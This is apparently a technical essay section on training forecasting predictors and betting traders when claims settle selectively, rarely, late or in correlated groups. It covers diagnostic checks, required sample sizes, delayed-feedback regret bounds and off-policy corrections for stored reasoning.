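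Traders also have an incentive to bet only on claims that are easy to settle. Suppose one group of claims settles 90% of the time and its prices are 0.05 too low, while another settles 10% of the time and its prices are 0.30 too low. If settlement doesn't depend on truth and open bets are refunded, a share earns 0.045 on average in the first group and 0.030 in the second. A trader with a limited budget will choose the first group, although the predictor's mistake in the second is six times as large. Dividing each profit or loss by the claim's chance of settling would correct this incentive, but it would make payments in the second group rare and large. It also requires that a claim's chance of settling not depend on whether the claim is true. A random audit can ensure this only if every audited claim settles.

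### Checks for selective settlement

A trainer can run most of the following checks on the prover's existing record.

1. Report the range of possible answers. With 300 proofs, 100 refutations and 600 open claims, the share of true claims is between 30% and 90%. A single figure without this range hides how much depends on assumptions.

2. Compare the share of true claims at different costs. If each budget settles 60% of the remaining true claims and 20% of the remaining false ones, the verdicts from the first budget are 75% true, those from the second 60% and those from the third 43%. A trend like this is a warning that the open claims may be different again.

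3. Check calibration by proof length. The trainer groups settled claims by the length of their proofs or refutations, using one prover throughout, and compares the average price in each group with the share that settled as true. Large errors in the group with the longest proofs suggest that the prices of open claims are unreliable too.

4. Repeat these comparisons for each field and logical form, because opposite biases can cancel in the total.

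5. Train on cheap verdicts and test on expensive ones. The trainer hides every claim that took more than, say, a tenth of the budget to settle, trains the predictor on the rest and scores it on the hidden claims. This imitates the step from settled to open claims without requiring any new proofs.

The second check would have worked well in the Equational Theories Project, using time instead of proof cost. After day 9, every new verdict was a refutation, a strong hint that the remaining claims were also false, weeks before the last of them settled.

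## Learning from settlements that are few and late

Even if the trainer corrects for selective settlement, there may be too few verdicts to learn much from. Suppose the predictor quotes 0.90 for claims of a certain kind, of which 85% are true. For this gap to equal two standard errors, the trainer needs

4 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² = 204

settled claims. If 2% of claims settle, that takes about 10,200 claims.

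### How many settlements reveal an error

The number depends heavily on the size of the error. The table repeats the calculation for other true rates, with the price still at 0.90.

| Share of claims that are true | Settled claims needed | Claims needed if 2% settle |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 | 1,050 |
| 80% | 64 | 3,200 |
| 85% | 204 | 10,200 |
| 88% | 1,056 | 52,800 |

These figures are optimistic. With 204 settled claims, the measured gap varies around 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025, so it exceeds two standard errors only about half the time. To catch the error 98% of the time, the trainer needs 816 settled claims, or 40,800 claims in all.

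Comparing Brier scores takes longer than comparing the price with the share of true claims. Quoting 0.90 instead of 0.85 raises the expected score by only 0.05², or 0.0025, while the difference on a single claim has a standard deviation of about 0.036. The expected difference reaches two standard errors only after 816 settled claims.

### What a trader learns from rare payments

A trader that sells one share in each of 100 such claims at 0.90 makes good bets. If the trainer refunds bets on open claims, the trader gains 0.90 on each claim that settles as false and loses 0.10 on each that settles as true. If 2% of the true claims and 2% of the false ones settle, its average profit is 0.10 per batch of 100.

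Selling the shares is profitable only over many batches, when the occasional large gains outweigh the frequent small losses. The trader that sells loses money in 61% of batches, breaks even in 13% because nothing settles, and profits in only 26%. A trader that buys the same shares is wrong to do so, yet it makes money in 61% of batches. A training method that considers only which trader did better in each batch, and not by how much, would teach the trader to buy.

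Choosing among traders also rewards luck. If 20 traders with no skill each make 204 independent settled bets, the luckiest will finish, on average, about 1.9 standard errors above break-even. A trader that correctly sells at 0.90 will average 2.0 standard errors above break-even. The trainer should therefore test the apparent winner on new settlements before keeping it.

Traders who are right also gain influence slowly. In the market that Beygelzimer and colleagues studied, each trader's influence on the price is proportional to its money. Suppose one trader has 1% of the money and correctly gives these claims a probability of 0.85, while everyone else says 0.90. The ratio of its money to everyone else's is multiplied by 0.85/0.90 when a claim settles as true and by 0.15/0.10 when a claim settles as false. The trader needs about 376 settlements to have as much money as the others combined,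 which takes nearly 19,000 claims if 2% settle. This assumes that each bet settles before the next one is made, so no money is locked in open bets.

The truth of a claim doesn't depend on who bet on it, so once a claim settles, the trainer can calculate what any bet on it would have earned. Even traders that stayed out can then learn from the settlement. *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (2026), which trains a forecasting agent on data that arrive over time, similarly scores every stored alternative forecast against one outcome. Scoring more bets doesn't remove the luck in the outcome itself.

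If a model searches and reasons at length before quoting a price, a single outcome has to serve as feedback on every step. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, trained models that investigate a stock with software tools and then predict its return. They added a critic, which estimates at each step how much reward to expect, so that training can compare the result with that estimate. On a 0–100 score for the direction and size of the forecast, an 8-billion-parameter model started this training at 40.7 and reached 47.0 with the critic. It reached 42.0 without a learned critic and 41.4 with GRPO, which compares attempts only with one another.

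### Claims that settle together

All of these sample sizes assume independent claims. Consider 30 claims that some program solves 3-SAT within a constant times 2^(δn) steps, with δ equal to 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.30. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 settled them all as true. A trader who had bought all 30 would have had 30 wins that count as only one independent success.

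A standard formula gives the effective number of claims. If n settled claims come in groups of m, and the outcomes within a group have correlation r, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent claims. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 204 settled claims are worth only 37.

Delay makes the problem worse, because a predictor may have to forecast a whole group before learning anything about it. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) study this in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, using groups of 1, 10, 100 and more predictions, as in the earlier example about digits of π, except that each group depends on one coin toss. Forecasting the true probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 per prediction, while always forecasting heads with certainty gives a loss of 0 or 1. The latest group makes up at least nine tenths of all predictions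 so far, so whenever its coin lands heads, the average loss from always forecasting heads falls to a tenth or less, which is lower than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5.

If the comparison also includes a gambler who always forecasts tails, no forecaster can keep its average loss close to that of whoever is currently ahead. Giving later predictions less weight can balance groups that grow tenfold, but the same weights fail if the groups grow faster.

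The paper's solution is an algorithm called EvOp, which compares two forecasters only on a chain of claims. A claim joins the chain only if the two forecasts differ by more than a set margin and the outcome of the previous claim in the chain is already known. A gambler can then win only one comparison per coin. EvOp follows the forecaster that does best in its least favourable comparison. If some forecaster makes the best possible predictions on a sequence of claims, EvOp's predictions on that sequence converge to that forecaster's.

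The method discards most of the data. The first 11,111 tosses in the example come from five coins, so they allow at most five comparisons. The paper calls its bounds on the time to convergence "very, very weak" and the algorithm impractical.

In a finite training run, the trainer can use all the settled claims but group related ones, give each group the weight of one claim, and calculate standard errors from differences between groups. This requires knowing which claims are related. For claims settled in Lean, software can check whether their proofs rely on the same recent lemma.

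### When a logical inductor is right on average

The theorem mentioned earlier, that a logical inductor's prices are right on average over suitable claims, also depends on spacing claims out. Garrabrant and colleagues call it unbiasedness from feedback. Let pᵢ be the price of claim i on day i, yᵢ its truth value and wᵢ a weight between 0 and 1. The theorem gives conditions under which the average error

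Σwᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ) / Σwᵢ

tends to 0 as the market runs. They are:

- A fast program can write down the claims, and the axioms prove or refute every one.
- The weights add up to infinity, and a fast program can calculate them, even using the market's prices.
- Only claims on certain days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on have any weight, and a program can find the truth of claim f(n) in time proportional to f(n + 1).

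The last condition lets a trader learn how each weighted claim turned out before the market prices the next. The trader can then profit from any lasting bias while keeping its possible loss bounded. Without this spacing, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the average error comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again. The average may drift away from 0 in between, as it does when claims settle in ever larger groups.

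The days that count can be very far apart. If finding the truth of claim n takes 2ⁿ steps, the days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 satisfy the condition, so only four claims from the first 10,000 days count. The next day in this sequence has 19,729 digits. The theorem also applies to other such sequences, but each becomes just as sparse.

The theorem gives no useful rate of convergence, so a trainer can't use it to decide whether 200 settlements are enough or 200 million are needed. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the trade-off between computing time and speed of convergence as an open question.

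### What delay costs in online learning

Online learning, the study of predictors that learn as they predict, does provide rates. It measures regret, which is the predictor's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice of parameters in hindsight. Quanrud and Khashabi, in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, prove that ordinary gradient descent has regret of order √D, where D is the sum of the delays, if it applies each correction when the outcome arrives. A delay of 1 means that the outcome arrives before the next prediction.

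Delay increases regret because each late correction was calculated for an older version of the predictor. If a correction arrives after 100 other updates, the predictor has moved in the meantime by at most the combined size of those updates. Quanrud and Khashabi show that the total number of intervening updates over the whole run is at most 2D. A lower learning rate makes each update smaller but slows learning, and the rate that best balances these effects gives regret on the order of √D.

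For 10,000 claims with an average delay of 1, D is 10,000 and the regret is about 100, or 0.01 per claim. With an average delay of 100, D is 1 million and the regret is about 0.1 per claim. Getting back to 0.01 at that delay would take a million claims.

Better bounds exist for losses that curve upward everywhere, as the Brier score does when the predictor chooses a single price. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) bounds the delay's contribution to regret by σ ln T, where T is the number of claims and σ is the largest number open at once. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, obtain the same rate by splitting regret into a part from ordinary learning and a part from the predictor's drift while outcomes are missing. The table compares the bounds for 10,000 claims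 with equal delays. Both columns leave out constant factors, so changes between rows are more meaningful than differences between columns.

| Delay | General bound, per claim | Bound for one price and the Brier score, per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The general bound assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters and that the parameters and gradients stay within fixed limits. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so these numbers are only a rough guide for them. A predictor with low regret can also predict poorly if the best fixed choice of parameters is poor. For instance, a predictor whose only parameter is a single price for all claims may have no regret and still be unable to distinguish true claims from false ones.

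Claims that never settle fall outside the bound, because Ryabchenko and colleagues assume that all feedback arrives by the last round. Treating open claims as if they settled in the last round can make the bound useless. If 9,800 of 10,000 claims stay open, their average delay is about 5,000, so D is about 49 million and the bound is 0.7 per claim, whereas always quoting 0.5 guarantees a Brier score of 0.25.

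A few very late claims are easier to handle. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) points out that if one claim stays open until the end and the other 9,999 settle at once, that claim alone doubles D. *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (2019) gives a bound that skips such claims and adds 1 for each one skipped, and Ryabchenko and colleagues apply the same idea to a wider class of problems. Skipping a claim helps if its delay is more than about 2√D. But skipping 9,800 of the 10,000 claims adds 9,800 to the bound, or 0.98 per claim. If a fixed share of claims never settles, the bound grows in proportion to the number of claims.

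### Storing predictions until their claims settle

A predictor can quote a price today and learn from it months later if the trainer keeps a record, as FutureWorld does from one day to the next. The record should include the claim's exact wording and settlement rule, the evidence available at the time, the price, the trader's bets and the versions of both models.

Models that reason in writing need a fuller record. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) stores the probability with which the model generated each token (a word or part of one), because the software that generates text can differ from the software that trains the model, and recalculating the probabilities later may give different numbers. Guo and colleagues also store the exact text the model saw at each step, because the models replace parts of their notes with summaries as they work.

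The trainer should check open claims repeatedly because some answers appear late. For FutureWorld's daily test, Han and colleagues look up answers two days after releasing the questions, instead of one day as in training, which lets them score a larger share of the questions.

If the predictor reads a claim and directly outputs a price, delayed training is simple. When the claim settles, the trainer gives the claim and the stored evidence to the current predictor, gets a new price and applies the Brier loss to it. The verdict is as good a label as it would have been earlier. The trainer still needs the old price to pay the trader and to score the predictor fairly, because the current version may have learned the answer from other sources.

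Old bets are less reusable. Suppose a trader sold a share at 0.90, the right price is 0.85, and the predictor has since lowered its price to 0.80. Selling at 0.90 was a good bet, and the trader can still learn from it as long as the record includes the price. But if the betting term uses that old sale to update the predictor, it will lower a price that is already too low. The trainer should ask the trader for new bets at current prices before updating the predictor.

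### Learning from reasoning that an older model wrote

Reinforcement learning on written reasoning has a further complication, because an older model wrote the stored text. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each token's contribution by the current model's probability for that token divided by the older model's stored probability, so a token that has become twice as likely counts double.

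Small changes in token probabilities compound over a long text. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the whole text is 145 times as likely as before, and if each has become 1% less likely, it is less than a hundredth as likely. A few stored texts can then dominate an update. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes methods that cap the weights, and proposes rejecting the stalest texts when too many are waiting. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions lowering the learning rate when the weights leave few effective samples.

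*COPC* (2026) points out that even with weighted tokens, the estimate of how good each choice was still depends on what the old model wrote afterwards. Its method corrects both the weights and these estimates, and its gains persisted when the text came from a model 64 updates old. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) corrects a similar bias in the critic and reports stable training at a lag of 50 updates.

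A slow claim can take far longer than this to settle. At one update an hour, a year's delay is 8,760 updates. The delays in these experiments came from the time it takes to generate text, so the results don't show that the corrections would work at such long lags. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that correction does not make arbitrarily old data equivalent to fresh data.

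How much the model has changed matters most. *FlashREINFORCE* distinguishes policy lag, the number of updates since the text was written, from policy drift, the change in the model's probabilities. A year-old text may still be useful if the drift is small. If the drift is large, the trainer can have the current model reason about the claim again, using only the stored evidence. This takes more computation and works only if the model hasn't learned the outcome.

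### Mixing fast and slow claims

If the trainer updates the predictor whenever a claim settles, claims that settle quickly dominate the early training. Suppose that every week the trainer adds 100 claims that settle in a week and 100 that settle in a year. After a year, the predictor has learned from about 5,100 fast claims and hardly any slow ones. After two years, it has learned from about 10,300 fast claims and 5,200 slow ones.

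Once some slow claims have settled, the trainer can correct the imbalance by reserving a fixed share of each update for them. Early on, this repeats the same few claims many times, so the predictor may memorise their answers. Giving each slow claim more weight has much the same effect. Gradually increasing the share of slow claims seems safer.

A trainer can sometimes get early feedback on parts of a claim that settles slowly. In *When Tomorrow Becomes Today*, each forecast covers several future time steps, and the agent learns from it once the whole period has passed, while later forecasts remain open. For a conjecture, the trainer could add claims about special cases or bounded ranges, which should settle sooner. These would train the predictor on related mathematics, though they wouldn't determine the price of the full conjecture.

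### Testing whether fast claims teach anything about slow ones

Most settlements come from fast claims, but the most important prices may be for slow ones. To test whether learning carries over from fast claims to slow ones, the trainer can choose some slow claims at random before any of them settle, and exclude them and closely related claims from training. Both the original predictor and the one trained on fast claims quote prices for the chosen claims at the start. When the claims settle, the trainer compares the two predictors' Brier scores.

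For example, training might improve the score from 0.22 to 0.18 on new fast claims and from 0.22 to 0.21 on the slow ones, so that a quarter of the improvement carries over. If the change in score on a single claim has a standard deviation of 0.1, measuring an improvement of 0.01 at two standard errors takes

4 × 0.1² / 0.01² = 400

settled slow claims. The wait could be years. The repeated-squaring test bed would give an answer sooner, though only for claims that differ in delay and little else.

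The closest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues' stock forecasts, which cover periods of 1 to 126 trading days. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 49.3 on periods of up to 10 days and 43.7 on periods of 21 days or more. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 56.4 and 52.3. The skill therefore wasn't confined to short periods. But training included all the periods, so the results don't show how well a model trained only on short periods would forecast long ones.

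These scores also come from tasks chosen because the evidence available at the time supported what later happened. On all 412 candidate tasks from the latest test period, the larger model scored 35.2, a simple rule based on recent price trends scored 28.3, and the smaller model scored 25.9.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 questions generated from news articles and found that the model's long-term predictions became much more consistent. This is encouraging, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

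Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor suggest training a learner directly to predict slow results from fast ones. In their example, the learner sees the results of many small computations and trains to predict medium-sized ones, which are still small enough to check. It then uses the results of medium-sized computations to predict large ones that nobody can run. A trainer could do the same with conjectures, by showing the predictor claims that settled within a day and scoring it on claims that took a month. Success on the month-long claims would be some reason to trust the predictor on claims that take years, provided the slower claims resemble the faster ones in the ways it has learned to use.
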